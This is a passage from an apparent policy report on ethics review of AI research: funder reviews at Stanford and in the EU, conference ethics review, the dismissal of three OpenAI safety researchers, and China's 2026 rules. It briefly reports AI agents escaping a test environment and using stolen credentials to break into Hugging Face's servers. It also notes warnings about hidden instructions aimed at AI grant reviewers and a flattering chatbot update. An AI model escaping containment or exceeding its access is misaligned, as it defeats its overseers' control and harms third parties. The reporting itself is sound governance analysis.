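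The proposal is sensible but untested at AI companies, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks cover a developer's governance as a whole. European policy is moving in this direction. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make someone responsible for checking how they manage severe risks and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. But an audit's effectiveness depends on the board that receives it. At Meta, Zuckerberg chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so a report that criticizes him might go to him.

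### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

All of these arrangements depend on employees being willing to report bad news. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the dismissed employees gave very different explanations.

OpenAI had disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the site that had hosted GPT-4chan. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's investigation. OpenAI also asked METR, an independent evaluator that has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

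The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a later company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

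The researchers denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on October 8. They said they had not leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and that their communication with METR had been proper. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
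- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her the access for recruiting work, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so.
- Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

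The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to control what employees share, since outside evaluators need access to secrets that could help competitors or attackers. It may also have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the details. The researchers' accounts are specific, but the researchers are defending their reputations. Both sides could be partly right. Somebody could break a rule on handling information while doing legitimate safety work, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient.

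The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on the answer. If they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. The researchers said this was already happening and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors can see. Nolan argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

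OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another safety researcher for allegedly leaking information, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner said, in an account thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*, that the company had cited a memo about security as the reason he was getting "a firing and not a warning".

The three researchers dismissed in 2026 sent their letter to the company's Mission Advisory Council, its Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, as Bot Mutiny reported in *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee is the natural place for an appeal because it belongs to the board. A company could require such a committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who reviews safety or works with outside evaluators, after seeing the evidence and hearing from the employee. The committee could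 keep the details confidential and still tell staff whether it agreed that a violation had occurred. Written rules on what employees may share with an evaluator would also protect careful reviewers and make real violations easier to prove.

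## Making ethics review a condition of research funding

A company's ethics reviewers usually need the cooperation of the managers whose projects they examine. A research funder has more power because it can withhold money until the researchers have dealt with their project's risks, and it can do this early, while the plan is still easy to change. Stanford University has reviewed AI grants this way since 2020, and the European Commission runs a much larger scheme. The US Congress ordered the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic research, to introduce something similar by August 2024, but the agency missed the deadline.

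### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Bernstein and colleagues, who created it, describe a process with five steps:

1. *Statement.* Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their grant application. They describe the project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them. The ESR added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.
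2. *Merit review.* HAI judges the science as usual and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. *Panel.* At least two panelists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score the researchers never see. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
4. *Iteration.* All the researchers receive comments, and those with more worrying projects must reply in writing, sometimes more than once. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.
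5. *Release of funds.* The panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which keeps the final decision and then pays out the grant.

In the first year, one large grant was for an AI tutor that the researchers planned to test in schools. The panel asked how to make the tutor more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutor for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel then approved the proposal.

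An IRB could have protected the students in the trial, but it isn't supposed to consider long-range effects such as teachers losing their jobs.

The panelists are the applicants' colleagues, which could make frank criticism awkward. The ESR therefore keeps the first round of comments anonymous, and its chairs handle the correspondence after that.

### A tool for predicting toxic chemicals

In comments to the NSF, Stanford HAI (2024) described a team that wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Chemists could use such a tool to rule out dangerous compounds before making them, but others could use the same predictions to find poisons.

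The sample risks in the instructions helped the team notice this while writing its statement. The team promised to tell users what the tool was for and to monitor how they used it. The panel encouraged stronger measures because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the ESR voluntarily, and their request led it to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

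The panel was right to want more than a notice about intended uses, which a poisoner would ignore. But Stanford HAI doesn't report which safeguards the team finally adopted, or whether it released the tool. Those details matter because nobody can monitor a model that strangers have downloaded. The panel could have set a more specific condition, such as requiring the team to return to the panel before publishing the trained model.

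### What the first-year evaluation measured

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed-grant proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and got responses from 23 of the 35 projects. Every respondent was willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure, which is wide because the sample is small. About a third of those who reported an influence agreed only "somewhat" that there had been one. The survey also left out the large grants, which had received the most scrutiny.

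Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something concrete they had changed because of the review, and one of these had refocused the project's main research question on privacy. Six expected the review to affect their work but were too early in their projects to name a change. Five saw no effect, and one said the advice concerned data the team had already collected. Another researcher, whose project the panel had sent back, said the last round felt like "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the design.

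The panel raised risks in 26 of the 35 seed proposals that the researchers had missed or left out. This is the strongest result in the evaluation, because it doesn't depend on what researchers thought of the process.

But none of this shows that the ESR prevented any harm. The evaluation had no comparison group, and nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few applied to the program partly because it included an ethics process, so they were probably more receptive than most. Researchers can also think hard about a risk and find the experience valuable without changing much about the system they build.

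The panel approved every project, perhaps because it persuaded every team to manage its risks, or perhaps because it was too lenient. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. One team was developing a model to analyze remote sensing data for sustainability research, and argued that authoritarian governments would gain little from it because they could already collect the data they needed for surveillance. The panelists objected that this was an assumption and that naming a danger did not prevent it, but they let the project go ahead without requiring a reply.

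By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. Stanford HAI reported how often each risk came up in its projects:

| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening existing inequities | 60% |
| Erosion of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the model or tool | 34% |
| Excluding affected communities from the design | 26% |
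| Mistakes by users | 23% |

These figures show what people wrote about, not how serious each risk was or whether anyone reduced it. They also partly reflect the instructions. From the second year, the ESR gave applicants a list of the issues panelists had raised most often, which would lead more applicants to mention those issues.

A more convincing evaluation would see a few years later whether the teams had kept their promises. Some promises would be easy to check. For example, a team developing a sensor to detect stress at work agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project, so an evaluator could read the papers. Experts could also compare the finished designs of reviewed and unreviewed projects without knowing which had been reviewed.

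### The European Commission's ethics appraisal

The European Union's current research program, Horizon Europe, funds companies as well as universities. Applicants fill in a table of ethics issues covering topics such as human participants, personal data, animals, military use and potential misuse of results. The European Commission added a section on AI for this program. An applicant who answers "yes" to any question must write a *self-assessment* that identifies foreseeable ethics issues and explains how the project will comply with the rules. The self-assessment must cover the "likely impact" of the work, which can include harm to people outside the study.

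AI projects also get a technical check. According to Karatzas (2022), in *Horizon Europe ethics general*, the scientific evaluators say whether a project will use or develop AI and, if so, judge the AI's technical robustness, which includes accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack. The ethics experts then take this judgment into account. This division of labor is sensible because a philosopher may not be able to tell whether a medical model makes too many mistakes to be safe.

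In the next stage, *screening*, two ethics experts read the full proposal and the self-assessment, according to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe ethics screening* (2022). They can clear the project, clear it on conditions or send it for a full *assessment* if the issues are serious or complex.

At least four outside experts carry out the assessment. They can impose requirements or ask for more information, and they decide whether the project needs *checks* while it is running. Refusal is difficult by design, and *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* explains that the experts must hold a second assessment before declaring a proposal ethically unacceptable.

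The experts can also require the researchers to appoint an independent ethics adviser, who reports to the Commission or another funding body. Some projects need only a mentor, who can work in the same department as the researchers and does not have to report to the Commission. Mentors are therefore much less useful for oversight than for advice.

The Commission also published guidance on "ethics by design" for AI in November 2021. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) defines ethics by design as building legal requirements and ethical principles into the design, development and monitoring of a system. For the toxicity predictor, this might mean deciding at the start who should have access to the model and building access controls alongside it.

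If the Stanford team had applied to Horizon Europe, it would probably have had to answer "yes" in the sections on AI and misuse. Assessors could then have required an independent adviser, whereas the researchers at Stanford sought more advice voluntarily.

### How many projects the Commission flags

The most detailed figures come from the previous program, Horizon 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined 8,482 proposals that two flagship funding schemes had selected between 2016 and 2019. Ethics reviewers attached conditions to 58% of them. The other 42% either raised no ethics issues or had dealt with them adequately.

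In the proposals with conditions, the experts identified more than twice as many issues as the applicants had:

| Field | Issues identified by applicants | Issues identified by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 3,719 | 7,652 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2,916 | 6,055 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 1,367 | 4,576 |

Most AI proposals would have been in the last group, where applicants missed the largest share of issues. But these figures exaggerate how much applicants miss in general, because Buljan and colleagues left out the proposals that the experts had cleared, including those whose applicants had handled their ethics issues well. Many of the extra issues were also fairly routine matters of health, safety or work outside the EU. The Horizon 2020 table had no section on AI, so the study can't show how well the experts spotted AI's dangers.

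The Commission also gave up some of its leverage by letting many requirements fall due after the researchers had signed the grant agreement. This was true of more than 99% of the requirements in the schemes for doctoral and postdoctoral training, and 26% of those for European Research Council grants. The requirements were still binding, but a funder will find it harder to stop a project that has already hired its staff than to delay one that hasn't started.

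The Ethics and Research Integrity Sector's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2023) reports that 57% of eligible proposals raised at least one ethics issue, but only about 10% of signed projects had ethics conditions. Nearly all the rest had full clearance.

This followed a change in the Commission's rules and doesn't mean that researchers had become much better at ethics. Under the new rules, experts flag ordinary issues without writing specific requirements for them. Instead, the applicants' own declarations become part of the grant agreement, and the researchers must keep documents showing that they comply.

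The new approach saves work and lets experts concentrate on serious cases. It also legally requires researchers to do what they said they would, which Stanford's process may not. But it depends more on applicants describing the risks of their own work well, and the Horizon 2020 figures suggest that many don't. Neither the Commission's figures nor the Stanford survey measures how much harm the reviews prevented.

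### Proposals for the program after 2027

Horizon Europe still uses the current procedure. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) takes applicants through both self-assessment and screening. The next program, planned for 2028 to 2034, may require less.

Under the European Commission's proposal, applicants would have to provide an ethics self-assessment only in funding competitions named in the Commission's work program. The proposed article on ethics doesn't mention screening by the Commission, but it requires researchers to get any mandatory approvals from national or local ethics committees before starting the relevant work. Those committees mostly protect research participants, so an AI project without participants could receive no outside ethics review.

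The change may be smaller than this suggests, because the work program could name nearly every competition and some form of assessment seems likely to survive. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text on the Rules for participation and dissemination* (2025), which reflects negotiations among national governments, keeps the Commission's ethics article almost unchanged. Another article allows more than the usual seven months to sign a grant when a project is "submitted to an ethics assessment".

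On November 10, 2026, the European Parliament's research committee adopted its position on the Horizon plan (*EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, The Brussels Times, 2026), but the final rules could still change. Anyone who wants AI projects to keep getting outside review should ask for a sentence in the regulation that makes screening compulsory, since a work program is much easier to change.

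### The overdue US requirement

Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the NSF's director until August 9, 2024 to change the instructions for grant proposals. Applicants would have to address ethical and societal considerations where these applied, and the NSF would have to evaluate their answers before making an award. Applicants could describe foreseeable risks to society, including harmful products that the research could make possible, and explain how they would reduce those risks.

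Making ethics review a condition of funding would reach a lot of AI research that IRBs never see. A team seeking NSF funding for a toxicity predictor would have a reason to consider, before starting work, how someone could use it to poison people.

The law is fairly weak, though. Applicants can assert that no risks are readily apparent, and the director decides how much the answers should affect awards. Stanford's panel raised new risks on about three-quarters of the seed proposals, so an applicant not seeing a risk is poor evidence that none exists. Unless somebody checks these assertions, the researchers who most need help will be the least likely to get it. The law also only calls for the NSF to encourage researchers to update their answers in annual reports.

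The NSF published a request for public comments on August 27, 2024, 18 days after the deadline for finishing the job. Two respondents disagreed about who should do the reviewing. Stanford HAI suggested adding questions about harm to the "broader impacts" statement that applicants already write, and putting one or two suitable reviewers on the existing merit panels. FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, wanted a uniform process outside merit review. It pointed out in its *Washington Update* that the NSF chooses merit reviewers for their knowledge of a scientific field and that they may not be able to judge ethical or security risks.

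FASEB's plan is closer to what Stanford itself does, and it makes reviewers less likely to overlook a serious risk because the science is exciting. Stanford's suggestion would be cheaper for an agency that handles a huge number of proposals. The NSF could combine the two by asking every applicant the same short questions and sending only the worrying answers to a separate panel.

The requirement still appears not to be in force in late 2026. It would naturally go in the NSF's proposal guide, but the agency has postponed the edition planned for fiscal year 2026. According to Health Research, Inc., a New York nonprofit that administers research grants, the NSF is waiting for the White House budget office to revise the general rules for federal grants. Until then, applicants must use the previous edition with supplementary guidance that took effect on December 8, 2025.

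The delay to the guide is only a partial excuse for not adding the ethics requirement. The NSF has said it will keep issuing separate policy notices, including ones to implement statutes, so it could add the requirement without waiting for the new edition.

### What other funders ask about AI

Many funders ask about ethics or the benefits of research, but few have a process aimed at the harm an AI system might do to society. In Canada, researchers can apply for federal grants without ethics approval but need it before the funder releases the money, according to the federal innovation department's page *Ethics and integrity*. Stanford also requires review before it releases funds. But Canadian research ethics boards, like American ones, focus on research participants, so their approval is unlikely to cover the wider effects of an AI model.

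UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has asked applicants about the impact of their work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* argued in 2021 that such questions gave researchers little reason to mention negative effects, because funders' criteria focused on public benefit and the needs of society. An applicant in a tight competition would have to be unusually honest to volunteer that a project might help a dictator. Stanford's process reduces this problem because HAI decides that it wants to fund a project before the ESR panel reads about the risks, so applicants should have less to lose by being candid.

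Some newer policies instead address how researchers and funders should use AI themselves. In May 2026, the European Research Area Forum published the third version of its guidelines on generative AI in research. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026) reports that these non-binding guidelines recommend that researchers disclose substantial use of AI and discourage using it to evaluate proposals. They also warn funders that applicants may hide instructions in a proposal to influence an AI reviewer. The US National Institutes of Health has also restricted the use of AI in grant writing and peer review.

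These rules help keep funding decisions fair, but they wouldn't make anyone examine the toxicity predictor more closely, because a researcher could personally write every word of the application and still propose a dangerous system.

### Companies that pay for their own research

Grant conditions can reach companies that apply for funding. Eurostars, a European program for innovative small firms, requires applicants to assess the ethics of their projects. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2025) lists AI and malevolent use among the most common ethics issues. A start-up that wanted a Eurostars grant to build a companion chatbot would therefore have to consider its risks, while a much larger competitor could fund a similar product itself without completing the assessment.

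The leading AI developers fund their training runs and product launches from investment and revenue, so no research funder could have delayed the flattering GPT-4o update or Meta's romantic chatbots by withholding a grant. The projects that funders can review may still matter, since companies often build on academic work, but funders can't use a review of the original research to control what a company later does with it.

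Academics can sometimes avoid the condition too. Bernstein and colleagues answer concerns about academic freedom by noting that researchers who dislike the ESR can seek funding elsewhere. This is a good defense of one program at one university, but it also means that a team with a risky project can take it to a less demanding funder, including an AI company. If every major funder adopted similar conditions, review would be harder to avoid, but the objection about academic freedom would also become more serious.

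A company could copy the mechanism by making another resource depend on review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest jobs and internships. For a frontier developer, computing power would probably work better, because a large training run can't start without it and managers already decide who gets it. Reviewers whose approval a team needed to get computing power would have more influence than reviewers who only advised before a launch. But the company's leaders could overrule the reviewers or abolish the arrangement, whereas a grant applicant can't change the funder's rules.

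## Reviewing papers at AI conferences

A company that pays for its own research doesn't need a funder's approval, but its researchers often want to present their work at leading conferences, which can set conditions. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues found in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) that about 13% of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 had an author from Google, and a third had both company and university affiliations. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every author to write about the work's possible effects on society.

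### The impact statements of 2020

NeurIPS told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. Authors could write that the question didn't apply if their work was very theoretical. Reviewers checked whether the section was adequate, but NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of a poor one.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organizers passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic datasets. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues,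 2022) reports that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021, so it isn't clear how much the ethical concerns counted in the four rejections.

Most of the statements were short. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 from the accepted papers and found a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the model that Koko later used.

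About 10% of authors effectively declined to discuss any impact. The share was about a quarter in theory and optimization but only 2% in applied work. This is roughly what you would hope for, since someone writing a proof may have nothing to say about its effects on society.

The statements often mentioned privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. They used synonyms of "positive" more often than synonyms of "negative", an average of 4.6 times compared with 3.6. This is a crude measure, because a sentence denying any negative effects would presumably count as negative. But the result fits the writers' incentives, which are much like those of grant applicants.

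### Why a checklist replaced the separate section

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year. After considering a survey of authors, views from a workshop and other input, the 2021 organizers concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility about where to discuss it. They introduced a checklist covering matters such as reproducibility and review board approval. One question was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. NeurIPS encouraged this discussion but did not treat its absence as a reason for rejection.

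Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in only 768 of the accepted papers, or 32.9%. Their software searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so it may have missed a few discussions, but they found none in the dozen excluded papers they read.

Making the discussion optional probably removed many empty statements, but the remaining ones weren't obviously better. Liu and colleagues read 231 of them. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% described something the authors had done about one. More than a third discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms. Authors often left the problem to whoever used their method, or to future research. One team warned that people might use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them, but proposed only that somebody should prevent this.

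### What NeurIPS requires in 2026

According to the NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook, the checklist is still compulsory and the separate section still optional. Authors must also follow a code of ethics. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It expects authors to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and to release high-risk models with safeguards.

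The rule on human participants covers some research that the Common Rule doesn't, because it applies whenever researchers, or a system they are testing, interact directly with participants, regardless of who funds the work. Researchers must go through their institution's review process. If there isn't one, they can use an informal equivalent, such as review by their peers. A company that wanted to present its test of a warmer chatbot at NeurIPS would therefore need some kind of review, but the product team's colleagues could provide it.

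ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine-learning conference, is stricter than NeurIPS on this point. It requires approval from an ethical review board for any experiment on humans or animals and offers no informal alternative. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) explains that NeurIPS did not require authors to use review boards because access to them varies so much between countries. A strict rule would be hard on researchers whose universities have no board, but conferences could reasonably require board approval from large companies, which can pay a commercial board.

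Ethics reviewers mainly see papers flagged by the program committee, which consists of the ordinary reviewers and the chairs above them. The ethics reviewers comment on the risks and harms of the work and recommend ways for the authors to reduce them. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, with a main review period of two weeks in July.

Ethics reviewers can't block a paper. Only the program committee can, and it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In those cases, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics review. This protects authors whose papers were flagged by mistake, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often the committee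 ignores good advice.

Liu and colleagues examined 96 ethics reviews from 2021 and found that two-thirds recommended adding something to the paper, while 6% recommended removing something. One reviewer wanted the authors to remove experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. The reviews of most rejected papers were private, so the sample may leave out some of the more serious cases.

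### How many papers get flagged

For three years NeurIPS published the number of main-track papers that its reviewers flagged. The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* by Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), and the others from a later NeurIPS post (2023).

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
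| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |

The 2022 figure is uncertain because Luccioni and colleagues had earlier reported 419. Papers in a separate datasets track were more likely to be a problem, and reviewers flagged 11% of them in 2023.

NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published flag totals for 2024 to 2026. Its main track grew to 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025), so the 2023 rate would have produced about 690 flags that year. Flags have risen faster at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, where Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026 (*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, 2026).

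A 2021 experiment suggests that reviewers often don't flag the right papers, which makes a low flag rate a concern. NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it.

Many flags were also mistaken. Bengio and colleagues report that when two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed on whether there was one in another 26%. Some of the original reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. They also missed papers on generating faces and papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The organizers found these late in the process by searching for keywords. A keyword search is a crude way to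 trigger review, but it applies the same test to every paper, so it makes sense to run one at the start.

### How ACL sorts its flags

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, puts more effort into sorting out which papers need ethics review. Reviewers must justify a flag in writing, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full review. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) tell reviewers not to flag a paper merely because it uses human annotators, covers a sensitive topic or lacks an ethics section. They complain that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrive with no justification or with a comment like "no ethical concerns".

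The sorting saves a lot of work. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) records 391 flagged papers, and the chairs thought 75 of them needed a full review. Reviewers found major issues in 27 and recommended rejecting another four.

ACL's ethics reviewers don't make the final decision on a paper. Authors get their reviews through a shared system, then decide whether to submit the paper to a particular conference. Seven papers with serious issues went on to the ACL conference, which rejected four and accepted three. Authors submitted only one of the four papers that the ethics committee wanted to reject, and ACL rejected it. Authors could still submit the other three elsewhere.

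### What authors do after a rejection

Nishi and colleagues searched for later public versions of ICLR submissions that reviewers had flagged and that were rejected or withdrawn. They found 446 and compared each with the original to see whether the authors had addressed the reviewers' concern.

| Change after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 |
| Mainly a change in wording | 153 |
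| A change to methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the authors hadn't changed the part of the research that the reviewer objected to. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing identifying details, getting participants' consent or restricting access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview took part. One, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, compared peer review to a "coin flip".

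The 83% figure probably makes ethics review look worse than it is. Nishi and colleagues counted every flag, and if ICLR's reviewers are anything like those at NeurIPS, many of the flagged papers had no ethical problem to fix. The study also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, as well as accepted papers, over which a conference has more power. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted on ethical conditions in 2021 appeared at the conference. Still, 153 teams thought the concern deserved new wording but not new research, which mistaken flags don't easily explain.

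### Reviewing work that is already finished

By the time authors submit a paper, they have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments. A conference could have refused to publish the Zurich team's Reddit study, but it couldn't have protected the people on the forum. In 2015, SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, had to decide whether to publish a study that had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test for internet censorship without asking them. After long debates, the program committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy.

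Late review is more useful for harms that come from publication itself. If the Stanford team submitted its tool for predicting toxic chemicals, an ethics reviewer could still ask the team to withhold the trained model or control who gets access. But NeurIPS lets authors post preprints, so the model may be public before any reviewer sees the paper.

Conferences also can't control what a company publishes itself. OpenAI had to write an impact statement for its GPT-3 paper because it wanted to present the paper at NeurIPS. Reflection published its influenza trial in its own technical report, which didn't need a conference's acceptance. A company can also launch a product without publishing a paper. The companies that least need a conference's approval are also the ones building the most capable models, so I don't expect this kind of review to restrain frontier development much.

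### The case for norms

The best argument for conference review is that it is cheap and reaches nearly everyone in the field. NeurIPS had 396 volunteer ethics reviewers in 2023, and its checklist covers more than 20,000 papers a year, including many by researchers who would never otherwise deal with an ethics committee. Even a weak effect on each researcher could add up.

There is some evidence of an effect. NeurIPS papers from the first two years of the checklist reported independent ethical review much more often than AAAI papers did, though the two conferences may attract different researchers. The share of NeurIPS dataset papers that reviewers flagged also fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The organizers took this as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously, but reviewers may have become less inclined to flag papers.

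Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford launched their own review efforts and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. That would be valuable, since those reviews can happen before the work is finished. But the NeurIPS process can't account for all of these efforts, because Microsoft's research program was years older and Stanford's began in the same year as the impact statements.

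Nishi and colleagues suggest making authors submit a plan for early ethics review before they can submit a full paper. This would deal with the timing problem, but requiring it of everyone would overwhelm the volunteers and delay thousands of harmless projects. A conference could require a plan only for certain kinds of research, such as studies that deceive people online, and accept approval from a funder or review board in place of its own review.

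Their other main proposal is much easier to adopt. Authors who resubmit a flagged paper would confidentially tell the new conference about the flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern, and the ordinary reviewers would not see the earlier review. This should limit the damage from a mistaken flag, and authors could no longer escape a justified one by sending the paper to another conference that had adopted the rule.

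## Requiring review by law: China, the European Union and South Korea

Laws can require review even at companies that never apply for research grants or submit papers to conferences. China has gone furthest, with 2026 rules that require companies, universities and hospitals to submit risky AI projects to an ethics committee. The European Union requires a regulator's approval for some tests on people, and South Korea makes ethics committees optional for companies.

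### What China's Measures cover

Ten Chinese government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adopted the Measures on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The bodies published the Measures in early April, effective immediately. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial English translation of all 37 articles.

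The Measures apply to AI research, development and "other activities" in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A project doesn't need human subjects or public money to qualify, so a frontier training run or a test of a model's hacking ability could need review.

The Measures are less clear about product launches. Applicants must describe the expected product and its intended users, so a committee can consider the planned launch. But no article requires the company to return to the committee for a separate decision before release. The person in charge only has to report changes in the ethical risks.

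The Measures also depend on somebody noticing a risk. They build on general science ethics rules from 2023, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) translates. Under those rules, an organization's ethics committee decides how to assess risk and guides staff through the assessment. The project leader applies for review if the assessment puts the project in scope, so a team as confident as the Zurich researchers might never apply.

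### The committee and the service centers

The articles require ethics committees "in accordance with" the 2023 rules, which make a committee compulsory for organizations whose AI research involves "sensitive" ethics areas but do not define "sensitive". A company with a harmless product may therefore not need its own committee, although Geopolitechs' commentary states that every company developing AI must have one.

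A committee must have at least seven members, including people from outside the organization, people of different genders, and experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organization pays for the committee and must ensure that it can work independently. The rules set no minimum number of outside members, so most members could be employees.

An organization without a suitable committee must send its projects to a service center, which local authorities or ministries can set up to review projects for others. This should help small companies that can't find seven qualified people for a committee. People who don't belong to any organization must also use a center. In principle, this would include a hobbyist like Yannic Kilcher, who created GPT-4chan.

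### Six criteria

The committee or center concentrates on six questions:

- *Human well-being.* Does the project have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable in relation to its benefits?
- *Fairness.* Are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable, and has the team taken steps against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms?
- *Control.* Can the system cope with extreme situations and interference, can users intervene in it, and are there plans for monitoring and emergencies?
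- *Transparency.* Does the team reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and try to make it explainable?
- *Accountability.* Do logs record enough to trace a problem to its source, and are the staff qualified?
- *Privacy.* Does the team protect personal data throughout the project?

These questions are much broader than those an IRB must consider under the Common Rule. A Chinese committee can weigh harm to people who don't take part in a study, and no rule requires it to ignore the long-range effects of the knowledge the study produces.

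The six criteria don't include informed consent, but the 2023 rules require committees to check it in projects with human participants. Those rules still apply on matters the 2026 Measures don't cover. A Chinese company that tested a warmer chatbot on lonely users might therefore have to obtain their consent, if the test counted as a science and technology activity.

### How a recommender would go through review

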